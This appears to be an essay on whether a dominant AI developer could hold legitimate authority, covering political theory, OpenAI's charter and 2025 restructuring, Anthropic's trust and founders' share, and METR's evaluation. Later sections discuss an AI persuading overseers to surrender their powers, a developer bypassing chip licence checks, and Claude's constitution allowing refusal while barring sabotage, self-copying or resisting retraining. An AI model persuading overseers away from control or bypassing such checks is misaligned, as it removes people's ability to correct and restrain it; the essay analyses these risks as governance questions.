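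According to Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, an institution with the right to rule is morally justified in making rules and trying to get people to follow them. People also have a reason to follow the rules, or at least not to obstruct them, that does not depend on what each rule says. A member of a tennis club, for example, has such a reason to obey its dress code, even if she finds it silly, because she agreed to the club's rules when she joined.

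Legitimacy matters most when people think the developer is wrong. Suppose the developer bans a kind of virus research. A biologist who agrees that the research is dangerous will stop anyway. One who thinks the ban is a mistake has a reason to comply while she argues against it, but only if the developer is legitimate, because being clever doesn't entitle it to her obedience.

A legitimate institution does not have to be perfectly just. Buchanan and Keohane point out that people disagree about what justice requires and need working institutions to make progress towards it. The developer could therefore make some unfair decisions and still have a right to rule.

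### Consent

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that nobody can have political authority over free adults without their consent. The developer's customers have accepted its terms of service, but other people have not agreed to anything.

David Hume replied to Locke's followers in 1748 that most people's consent is worth little. If sailors carry a sleeping man aboard a ship, he does not accept the captain's authority by staying, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea. A country whose hospitals and power stations ran on the developer's AI would be in a similar position. Buchanan and Keohane say much the same about the World Trade Organization, which a weak country has little choice but to join.

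Many governments violate their own citizens' rights, so they have no legitimacy to pass on when they consent on their people's behalf. Requiring every state to agree would give each tyranny a veto. Buchanan and Keohane conclude that a global institution normally needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, but that this consent is not enough.

A developer that wanted real consent would have to be easy to refuse. It could, for example, supply medicines and software repairs to countries that rejected its rules. It would lose much of its leverage by doing this. Few developers would accept that loss, so one that did would provide good evidence of its intentions.

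### Authorisation by voters

If a parliament voted to put the developer in charge of transformative AI, the developer would have a stronger claim to authority over that country's citizens, but not over anyone else. Even those citizens would have little influence as voters. They choose a parliament, which chooses a minister, who appoints a regulator, who approves the developer's general plan, and the developer's AI then makes millions of decisions. Buchanan and Keohane think that when such a chain is long enough, voters have influence in name only.

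A world vote would include everyone, but no law defines who could vote on what, and few people think of themselves as members of a world public. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, cite surveys from 70 countries in the 1990s in which only 15% of people identified mainly with their continent or the world. Giving a vote to everyone a decision affects would also have odd results, such as letting anyone who buys petrol claim a vote in OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries.

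AI might remove some practical obstacles to global democracy by translating debates and helping to run a secure vote of 8 billion people. But democracy also needs a free press, active citizens' groups and institutions that check officials. If the developer organised the vote and most people got their news from its model, a large majority in its favour would be weak evidence that its power was legitimate.

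### Raz and the value of deferring

The philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority is much more favourable to the developer. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that someone normally has authority over a person if she would act more fully on the reasons she already has by following their directives than by relying on her own judgement. Neither consent nor a vote is necessary. A patient who wants to recover, for example, will usually do better by taking the dose her pharmacist tells her to take than by working it out herself.

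On this view, if the developer judged pandemics and power grids better than anyone else, it would have some authority over those matters. But its authority would vary from person to person, covering a minister who knows little about viruses but perhaps not a virologist who knows more than the developer about the virus she studies.

Raz later added that authority does not extend to matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Although a matchmaking program might choose better husbands than people do, people would still be entitled to choose their own. A country is probably also entitled to decide for itself how to educate its children or what to do with its wealth. Raz also thought that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about who has authority over them. Outsiders would have trouble forming such beliefs about the developer if they could not check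 its record.

Stephen Darwall, another philosopher, objected that a good reason to follow someone's directions does not give that person a right to issue orders. A woman might save money by doing whatever her neighbour, an excellent accountant, says about her taxes. He would still have no right to order her to do it, or to complain that she had wronged him if she refused. I think this is right about strangers, so the developer's expertise does not give it a right to issue orders, even if people would be foolish to ignore that expertise.

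### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane proposed a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the WTO and the IMF. It includes the consent of democratic states and three tests of conduct. An institution must not persist in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its claim to legitimacy is weaker if a feasible alternative would provide far more. It must also have integrity, meaning that its actions roughly match its stated procedures and goals.

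The United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food while under sanctions, shows how an institution can fail the integrity test. More than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle, and critics accused UN bodies of ignoring their own rules for supervising the money.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution passes these tests. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also require it to justify its important policies in public and to give critics, including those who think it answers to the wrong people, the facts they need. If it refuses, critics may presume it is illegitimate, just as a used-car buyer may suspect a serious fault if the seller won't let a mechanic inspect the car.

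The imagined developer would do well on human rights and could do well on integrity. On benefits, it should be compared with other ways of running the same AI. If the developer's AI cured cancer, but a public body could have used it to cure both cancer and malaria, the cancer cure alone would not show that the developer does well on benefits.

The demand for information would be harder to meet. Some secrets are justified, as the withheld weaknesses in cryptography probably were, and Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions to openness. But the developer would decide which of its own secrets were too dangerous to publish. Buchanan and Keohane also rely on journalists and campaigners to hold scattered pieces of information without an institution's staff knowing. Staff behave more carefully because somebody might put the pieces together at any time. An AI that could read everything these outsiders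 had published might put them together before the outsiders did.

Even a developer that passed every test would need a further argument to justify disarming anyone. Buchanan and Keohane's account of legitimacy is meant for institutions that do not generally use force, and the right to rule it describes does not include a right to coerce.

### Lake and the supply of order

David Lake argued in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) that a dominant state can earn authority by supplying order. Weaker states give up some freedom in return for security and stable rules. If the bargain is good enough, they come to accept the dominant state's commands as rightful. Lake found that states under American authority spent less of their income on defence than others and were more likely to join American wars.

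This evidence fits Lake's theory, but it has other explanations. Olson and Zeckhauser had already shown that small allies tend to free-ride on large ones, so their low defence spending need not mean they accept the leader's authority. A country may also join a war because it is afraid to refuse.

A developer that prevented wars and kept payment systems running would maintain a great deal of order, and many people might come to accept its authority. However, how much people value that order depends on what they would have without it, which a dominant developer could influence. If it stopped others from building their own defences, they would have good reason to be grateful for its protection, but their acceptance would give it only perceived legitimacy.

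### The kind master

Philip Pettit's objection to domination would apply however well the developer behaved. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argued that domination by itself makes people unfree. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably, but only as long as the master stays kind. Pettit later used the example of Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband adores and indulges her. Under the law and customs of the 1870s, he could still forbid nearly anything she did, so she has learned to charm him.

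A health minister whose country relied on the developer's medicines might, like Nora, keep quiet about a policy he disliked, even though the developer had never threatened anyone.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a different theory of freedom, answer that the likelihood of interference matters. In their view, a slave loses little freedom to a master who has the power to interfere but almost certainly never will. This reply has some force, but it would be hard to estimate how likely a developer is to interfere, because its leaders could change or a government could seize it, and someone else would then hold the same power.

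Pettit thinks an institution can have great power without dominating people if they share control over it. People can share control over a strong police force, for example, through courts, elections and complaints. On this view, the developer could avoid dominating people by giving them real control over it, but not by being kind.

The best defence of an unchosen developer is that emergencies leave no time to ask for consent. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim who would otherwise die, but not on a sleeping patient who could be asked when she wakes. Suppose the developer learns that a careless rival will release an AI next week that could help anyone design a plague. If only the developer can stop the release, it should not have to win a global vote first. Buchanan and Keohane similarly think that an institution might fail one or two of their tests and still be legitimate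 if there is no feasible alternative, going without it would be bad enough, and it is able and willing to correct the failure.

People have long tried to limit this defence because rulers abuse it. The Roman Republic gave a dictator great power in a crisis, but a consul had to appoint him, and he normally had to step down within six months. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and Rome abolished the office after his murder. Under international law, a state can plead necessity only if breaking its obligation was the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. A state that helped cause the danger cannot plead necessity. A developer that had joined a race to build dangerous AI might well have helped cause the danger it cites.

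Emergencies also usually end. Once the accident victim wakes, the surgeon has to ask her about further treatment. Some dangers from AI may be permanent, because someone could always build another dangerous system. That might justify a permanent guard, but there would then be time to decide who it should be.

### Two models of accountability

A developer would dominate people less if they could judge and punish it. Grant and Keohane distinguish this kind of accountability from force. An earlier draft of their paper (Grant and Keohane 2004) gives the example of Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian president. NATO's 1999 war against Serbia punished his government without holding it accountable, whereas his election defeat and trial in The Hague did hold him accountable.

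They also distinguish accountability from checks and balances, which prevent an action by requiring someone else's agreement. A presidential veto can stop a bad law before it takes effect. Accountability, such as impeachment, comes after the action, although fear of it can prevent abuses.

Their two models differ over who is entitled to judge power-holders. In the participation model, power-holders answer to the people they affect, while in the delegation model they answer to those who gave them their power. Each model has one version for power-holders who follow instructions and another for those who use their own judgement.

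| | Answers to the people it affects | Answers to those who gave it power |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows instructions** | Direct democracy: it does what the people told it to do | Agent: it does what its employers want |
| **Uses its own judgement** | Populist: people like the results and give it more power | Trustee: it performs the duties of its office faithfully |

A trustee answers to whoever entrusted it with power. Grant and Keohane point out that companies, unlike international organisations, begin without authorisation from anyone who represents the world's people. A developer might be a trustee for its shareholders or its home government, but humanity has not entrusted it with power. If it cited a billion satisfied users as a reason to let it decide more, it would be closer to a populist leader than to a trustee.

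The two models can conflict. The World Bank, which lends to poor countries, answers mainly to the governments that fund it. Grant and Keohane say that senior officials who severely antagonise the US government have to resign, as the Bank's chief economist Joseph Stiglitz did. This is how accountability should work under the delegation model, but it does nothing for a farmer whose land a Bank project floods. Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, calls answering to one's backers internal accountability and answering to outsiders external accountability. A developer could have excellent internal accountability and almost no external accountability, since shareholders seldom object to profits made at other people's expense.

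Some trustees escape most kinds of accountability by design. Keohane (2003), in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, describes the US Supreme Court as a trustee of the public good. Its judges serve for life and Congress cannot cut their salaries, but they have to publish reasons for their decisions, which other lawyers will scrutinize. A developer might want the same independence, but the court's independence has limits, because elected politicians choose its judges and it depends on other people to carry out its rulings.

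### Which mechanisms would survive

Grant and Keohane list seven ways of holding the powerful to account in world politics. In the case of a developer today, managers can dismiss an engineer (hierarchical accountability), a regulator can restrict what the company does (supervisory), and funders can stop paying (fiscal). Courts can fine the company (legal), and customers and investors can leave (market). Other organisations in the field can refuse to work with it (peer), and criticism can damage its reputation (reputational).

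The table shows what would happen to each mechanism if a developer had no competitors, could fund itself, or were stronger than the state that regulates it. Each column changes only one of these conditions, so the funding column, for example, assumes that the developer still has competitors and is still weaker than the state.

| Mechanism | Only one developer | It funds itself | It is stronger than the state | Main reason |
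|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Survives | Survives | Survives | Leaders can still dismiss staff, but nobody is above the leaders |
| Supervisory | Weaker | Survives | Fails | A regulator needs independent expertise, and the strength to insist |
| Fiscal | Weaker | Fails | Weaker | Funders can only withhold money that the developer needs |
| Legal | Survives | Survives, though fines hurt less | Fails | Somebody has to enforce the court's ruling |
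| Market | Mostly fails | Weaker | Weaker | Customers who dislike the developer have nowhere else to go |
| Peer | Mostly fails | Weaker | Weaker | No comparable organisation can judge it or refuse to cooperate |
| Reputational | Weaker | Survives | Weaker | Criticism still hurts leaders who care about it, but costs them little else |

A sole developer under a strong state would resemble a town's only water company, but would be harder to regulate. Residents cannot switch to a competitor, but a regulator can limit the company's prices and a court can punish it for polluting the river. The water regulator can also compare the company with those in other towns and may be able to bring in a new operator. A sole developer's regulator could do neither, and might need the developer's own models to understand what it was regulating.

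Peer review would also be weaker for the same reason. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that an oil installation Shell wanted to sink held 5,000 tons of oil, far more than Shell had estimated. An independent certification body later broadly confirmed Shell's figures, which it could do because it understood oil installations at least as well as either side. A sole developer might have no outside reviewer who understands its newest model that well.

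The need for money has often forced rulers to listen. Charles I governed England without Parliament from 1629 to 1640, raising money in other ways, and recalled it only when he needed to pay for a war against the Scots. Grant and Keohane consider self-financing autocracies that need little from other countries, such as North Korea, very hard to hold accountable. A developer that earned more than it spent might never face that financial pressure. If it bought its chips from other companies, though, it would be less independent, because its suppliers could bargain with it.

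A developer stronger than the state would damage accountability most. Keohane notes that Stalin was officially an agent of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, but that a member who demanded an explanation from him would not have lived long. Similarly, a developer's charter could let a regulator dismiss its directors, but the regulator might not dare to do it. A strong state can restore much of the accountability that the other changes remove by funding a competitor, taxing the developer's profits or ordering it to admit inspectors.

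The table fits a private company better than a state programme, whose regulators and judges belong to the same government as the developer. Domestic courts and voters might still restrain the programme, but foreigners would have to rely on their own governments, which might be much weaker.

If all three changes happened together, almost nothing but criticism could still restrain the developer's leaders. Criticism has a poor record of restraining the very powerful. France, Germany and Russia tried to deny legitimacy to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, but the United States invaded anyway. A dominant developer's leaders might care more about their reputation than politicians do, but the developer's AI might write much of what the public reads about them.

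People who cannot hold the powerful to account often depend on campaigners or journalists to do it for them. MacDonald (2018), in *Accountability in Global Economic Governance*, warns that such proxies may have different interests from the people they claim to help. She also notes that some safeguards at international development lenders have been rolled back after years of reform. A safeguard that an AI developer accepts under pressure may likewise be removed once the pressure ends.

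More accountability is not always better. Grant and Keohane expected the World Bank to avoid building any more large dams after fierce criticism of its earlier ones, even where new dams would do good. A developer that feared criticism of every side effect might withhold a drug that would save many lives.

### Why a strong power might tie its own hands

Few leaders want to be accountable, because it limits what they can do, but dominant states have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studied what leading states did with the power they gained in major wars. A winner can dominate the other states, withdraw, or build institutions that restrain everyone, including itself. Such institutions reassure weaker states, which then cooperate more willingly. The institutions may also preserve an order that suits the winner after its lead has shrunk.

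In a democracy, a party that wins an election can change taxes but cannot cancel the next election, so the losers can accept defeat. Ikenberry calls this limiting the "returns to power". Roland (2003), reviewing Ikenberry's book, took the idea to be another way of saying that might should not make right.

The best example is the United States after 1945. Within a few years it helped found the United Nations, NATO and the main international lending institutions, and relations among the rich democracies stayed stable even after the Soviet threat ended. Ikenberry thinks democracies bind themselves more credibly than other states because outsiders can see how they make decisions and try to influence them. A proposed security guarantee failed in 1815 largely because the states involved could not make binding commitments. Russia's foreign policy, for instance, depended on the eccentric views of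 Tsar Alexander. A company controlled by a few founders may have the same difficulty making binding commitments.

Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the book but doubted that institutions such as NATO and the WTO bind a powerful state. The United States later blocked the WTO's appeals court, which supports that doubt.

A simple calculation shows when self-restraint pays. Suppose a developer that keeps its hands free gains 100 a year while it leads and 10 a year after others overtake it. If it accepts shared rules, it gains only 70 while it leads but 50 afterwards, because the rules then protect it too. If it expects to lead for a fraction *q* of the coming years, it does better with the rules when

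70*q* + 50(1 − *q*) > 100*q* + 10(1 − *q*)

which means when *q* is less than 4/7, or about 57%. A developer that expects to lead half the time should accept the rules. One that expects to lead 90% of the time should refuse them.

Ikenberry argues that a large gap in power makes binding agreements easier to reach, since the leader has room to make concessions and weaker states are eager for protection. That seems right as long as the leader expects its advantage to fade. A developer close to a decisive strategic advantage might expect to lead forever, and would then have no selfish reason to accept limits. The time to ask developers to accept limits is therefore early, while each still thinks it could lose.

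### Commitments that could outlast the change

A promise made early may not last. Suppose a developer promises to give away all its profits above a certain level. At first this costs it $1 billion a year, and a court could fine it $10 billion for stopping, so it pays. Ten years later the promise costs $1 trillion a year, and no court can make the developer do anything. It might still keep its word because its leaders are honest, but no one else could force it to.

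In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them not to release him, however much he begs. This works because the crew control the ropes and have wax in their ears, so they cannot hear the song. Outsiders who hold powers over a developer would need similar protection, since the developer's AI might be very good at persuading them to give those powers up.

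Control of the hardware is probably the hardest power to win back by persuasion. A developer could place its data centres in several countries and agree to get approval from, say, three of five governments before each large training run. It could not replace that many chips quickly, so the governments would have time to respond if it broke the agreement. The arrangement would fail if one country could seize all the data centres, or once the developer could make enough chips of its own.

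Independent inspectors could warn others before the developer became dominant, if by then they had their own experts and tools and access to its sites. But like the League of Nations' mandates commission, they would achieve little unless governments acted on their reports. Governments could not do that once the developer was stronger than they were.

Outsiders could also hold powers such as the right to dismiss directors or veto the release of a model. These powers would achieve little if dismissed directors could still control the developer's computers. Giving outsiders a copy of the model would be a stronger safeguard, because they could use it to defend themselves. But thieves would then have another place to steal the model from, and the outsiders might misuse it.

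An expiry date works only if the developer's power ends when nobody acts. When the talks to replace Intelsat's first agreement dragged on, the old rules stayed in force and the United States kept its majority. A clause that required a dominant developer to hand over its AI in 2035 would have the same weakness, since someone would have to make it comply. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless the user regularly obtains a new licence. If several governments had to approve each renewal, the developer would lose much of its computing power when they refused, unless it had learned to bypass the licence check.

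## AI companies that say they act for humanity

OpenAI and Anthropic both say their purpose is to benefit humanity. Each has set up a separate body that can choose and dismiss company directors, so that investors do not have final control. Neither company is dominant yet, and courts, governments and competitors can still restrain them both. The same questions apply to them as to Ruth and her block of flats: who appointed the trustee, who can see what it does, who can sue it and who can remove it.

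### OpenAI's charter and its later principles

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research group. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It expected to need a great deal of money and promised to minimise conflicts of interest that could get in the way of benefiting everyone. It also promised to avoid enabling uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power".

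The charter also promises that if a careful project with good values comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the final stage of development would become a race in which nobody had time for safety precautions. It planned to work out the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

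Keeping this promise would be expensive, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether a competitor was careful enough and close enough to building transformative AI. As long as its models are level with Anthropic's, it can say that neither company is about to get there first. If OpenAI kept the promise by joining forces with the other leading developer, the two would stop racing each other, but together they would be further ahead of everyone else than either is now.

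Eight years later, OpenAI's chief executive set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Neither the duty to humanity nor the promise to stop competing is among them. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further, but he does not promise that OpenAI would stop competing.

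The charter is still on OpenAI's website, so a reader cannot easily tell whether the two commitments still apply. Altman writes that OpenAI must be free to update its positions as it learns more, which is reasonable in such an unpredictable field. He also promises to be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, but he doesn't mention the charter.

Altman's newer document is better than OpenAI's charter on who has the right to decide. He says that democratic processes should settle the key decisions about AI, and that AI companies should not make them alone. The charter has no statement this clear. However, Altman does not say which decisions OpenAI would hand over, or to whom.

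### The restructuring of 2025

In 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by its non-profit, that could take money from investors. It capped their returns, initially at 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps would go to the non-profit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would lose control of the company.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in this, because the non-profit had its headquarters in one state and its legal registration in the other. These officials protect charitable property on the public's behalf. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring that October, and the two officials let it proceed on conditions that included these:

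- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must leave shareholders' profits aside.
- A committee of the foundation can order safety measures, and can even stop the release of a model. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors, including that chair, who do not sit on the company's board.
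- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

These are real constraints, and they show that officials can win concessions from a leading developer. The fourth is rather weak, though. Suppose six of the foundation's eight directors also run the company's board. If the company behaved badly, they would have to vote to remove themselves.

The restructuring also ended the caps on investors' returns. OpenAI argued that it needed to raise far more money than the old structure allowed, and investors prefer ordinary shares. The foundation received about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Whether humanity gained or lost by this depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose that the old caps would have allowed investors and staff $1 trillion between them:

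| Total that OpenAI pays out | Foundation's part with the caps | Foundation's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The two arrangements are worth the same to the foundation when *V* − 1 = 0.26*V*, where *V* is the total in trillions, or at about $1.35 trillion. The example is simplified, since the real caps varied and the foundation also received a right to more shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold. Still, the foundation gets more under the new arrangement if OpenAI becomes an ordinary large company, and probably less if OpenAI builds transformative AI and takes much of the world's income, which is the case the caps were meant for. OpenAI gave up the caps before they had cost investors anything close to a trillion dollars, which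 suggests that a promise to share enormous profits may not last until the company makes them.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it roughly $38 million in its early years. He later started xAI, a competitor. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and its leaders, arguing that they had breached a charitable trust by using gifts meant for a charity to build a business. OpenAI replied that Musk had himself supported plans for a profit-making company and now wanted to hold back a competitor. He may well have had that motive, but his claim could still be sound.

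In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the court did not decide whether his gifts had created a trust with binding terms, or whether OpenAI's leaders had broken it. The verdict also left unclear who may enforce such a trust. The attorney general normally does so, and the law lets donors sue only in limited circumstances. Musk's claim reached trial, but a verdict based on timing gives future donors little guidance.

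Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, is the official with the clearest right to enforce a charitable trust, but he stayed out of Musk's suit. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reports that he asked the judge to remove him, arguing that the federal court had no jurisdiction over him and that Musk had not stated a valid claim against him. Bonta was dealing with OpenAI directly at the time, and the conditions of October 2025 suggest that this was more productive. But his absence left Musk, a rich competitor, as the only person in court arguing that OpenAI had broken a promise to everyone.

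Time limits on lawsuits are generally fair, because memories fade and defendants need to know when a dispute is over, but they work badly for a trust for humanity. A 2019 change to how a developer shares its profits may harm nobody until its AI becomes very powerful, and by then the deadline to sue will have passed. People who are now children could not have sued in time.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

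Several former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. In 2023 Anthropic announced an additional safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and gave an economic argument for it.

In an ordinary company, only shareholders can elect, remove and sue the directors. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves by bargaining, but people who have no dealings with the company cannot. Someone living downstream from a chemical factory, for example, has no contract with it to renegotiate. Anthropic thought AI might affect outsiders more than any earlier technology, for good or ill, and that the law had not yet adapted. It makes less sense for directors to answer only to shareholders as those effects grow.

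Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of the company's stock, Class T, which gives it votes but no share of the profits. This stock lets the trust's five trustees elect and remove some of the directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), they would choose one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, a majority. The company must also notify the trust before taking certain major steps.

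Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, elect their own successors, and may not have a financial interest in the company. Their job was to prepare for extreme events, for example by making sure the company's leaders check new models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. Anthropic did not expect them to interfere in daily business.

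In law this is a "purpose trust", which has a goal instead of named beneficiaries. It therefore can't fail for having too many beneficiaries, as the trust for the inhabitants of West Yorkshire did. But no member of the public can sue as a beneficiary if the trustees neglect her.

### Whether the trust has any power

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on an online forum, raises two doubts about the arrangement. It first points out that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. If the trustees blocked a very profitable model, shareholders might vote to take away their power to do so. The second doubt is that the trust agreement allows the company, and groups of shareholders who have owned enough of it for long enough, to enforce the trust, even though the trustees are supposed to resist their interests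 when necessary.

Anthropic explained the first feature, the shareholder override, when it announced the trust. It called the trust an experiment, thought nobody was likely to get such a design right at the first attempt, and wanted a way to correct mistakes. That is a sensible reason for having some override. The majority that shareholders need would rise as the trust gained power, but the announcement did not say how large it would be. How much the override weakens the trust depends on that figure, since shareholders could reach 60% far more easily than 95%.

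By October 2026 the trust had filled three seats on a board of seven, electing Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and probably Chris Liddell. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) worked out who had elected whom from the company's certificate of incorporation. The trust was entitled to a fourth seat, which would have given it a majority, but that seat had been empty since a director resigned in May.

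The empty seat mattered because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. If the trust's three directors had opposed the other three, who included Amodei, he would have had the deciding vote. The board may never have divided this way, but a trust meant for emergencies went about five months without the majority that was its main purpose, and the trustees themselves were responsible for filling the seat.

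As loops also reported, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public at that time, so outsiders could not tell whether the trustees had promised to choose certain directors. loops thought Anthropic might publish both agreements when it sold shares to the public, but argued that it should not wait.

### The founders' share

Before going public in November 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American financial regulator. The filing describes a single Class F share, which belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Like the Class T stock, it has no claim on profits.

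Other shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%, so they cannot outvote the founders however many shares they buy. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. Four of the seven founders should therefore be enough to decide a vote. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and under ordinary rules they would lose most of their votes by doing so.

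There is a good case that one developer could legitimately build transformative AI as trustee for humanity. If Anthropic decided to delay a dangerous model for a year, its share price might fall sharply. In an ordinary company, angry investors could then elect directors who would release the model, but Anthropic's investors can't. Amazon and Google, which have supplied much of its money and computing power, hold mainly shares without votes. The founders may also understand the risks of AI better than most investors do.

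But the same share protects the founders if they are the ones who want to release it. The trust can then use its board majority to resist them. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees, whom the founders hired, would therefore matter most in a confrontation between the founders and the trust. Employees have their own class of stock, Class E, which carries votes only on certain limited matters.

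Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its membership supports this. Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a health charity, remains. Those who left include Paul Christiano, who founded an AI safety research group. The three newer trustees are Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They have plenty of experience of crises and government, which could be more useful than technical knowledge if the trust ever has to stand up to the company. They also all come from American institutions, although the trust's purpose is to benefit humanity.

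### What Anthropic trains Claude to refuse

Anthropic also wants its AI to be a check on the company. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, its family of models, describing the character and priorities it tries to train into them. The constitution lists a small group using AI to seize power illegitimately as one of the worst outcomes, and expressly says that the group could be Anthropic's employees or Anthropic itself. Claude should refuse to help with such a seizure, even if Anthropic asks.

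In Claude's constitution, Anthropic argues that soldiers and officials can refuse to help a would-be ruler, but AI might replace them. It therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that such a ruler would need. To judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power would remain subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether those involved are acting openly.

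Companies rarely train their main product to disobey them. But the check has a weakness, because Anthropic's leaders, whom it is supposed to restrain, control the training and could produce a new version of Claude without the refusal. The constitution covers the general models that Anthropic offers widely, but the company says the document does not fully apply to some of its specialised models.

Anthropic chose not to try to close this gap by training Claude to resist. Under the constitution, Claude may openly decline to take part, and should withdraw its help if Anthropic's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or fight attempts to retrain it or shut it down. These limits exist because nobody can yet verify whether an AI's judgement is good enough. A model that overruled its developer whenever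 it thought the developer illegitimate would be dangerous if it were wrong, and would hold power that nobody had given it.

Claude's refusal could slow down a coup by a few employees who had access to the model but could not retrain it. If the whole company were determined to stage a coup, it could retrain Claude, and the refusal would work only if other people noticed the retraining and could stop it.

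### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let outsiders examine how much its AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant, because some of the information would help people with bad intentions and some was commercially sensitive. It therefore decided to give independent evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions. It said these evaluators should be experts who own no shares in the company. A team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, got roughly the same access as an employee.

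METR's team did the work of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staff numbers.

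METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Scores on that index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, and METR was 95% confident that the true figure was between 1.5 and 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

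METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at only about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. He also cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

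The outside check produced information that people need to judge how dangerous a lead could become, and some of it was unwelcome to the company. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

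However, readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to reveal when it did so. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include the bottleneck analysis, on which the forecast for next year largely depends.

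Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. If five competitors learned from the published details how to double their own pace, everyone would have less time to prepare. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each one serves the public rather than the company.

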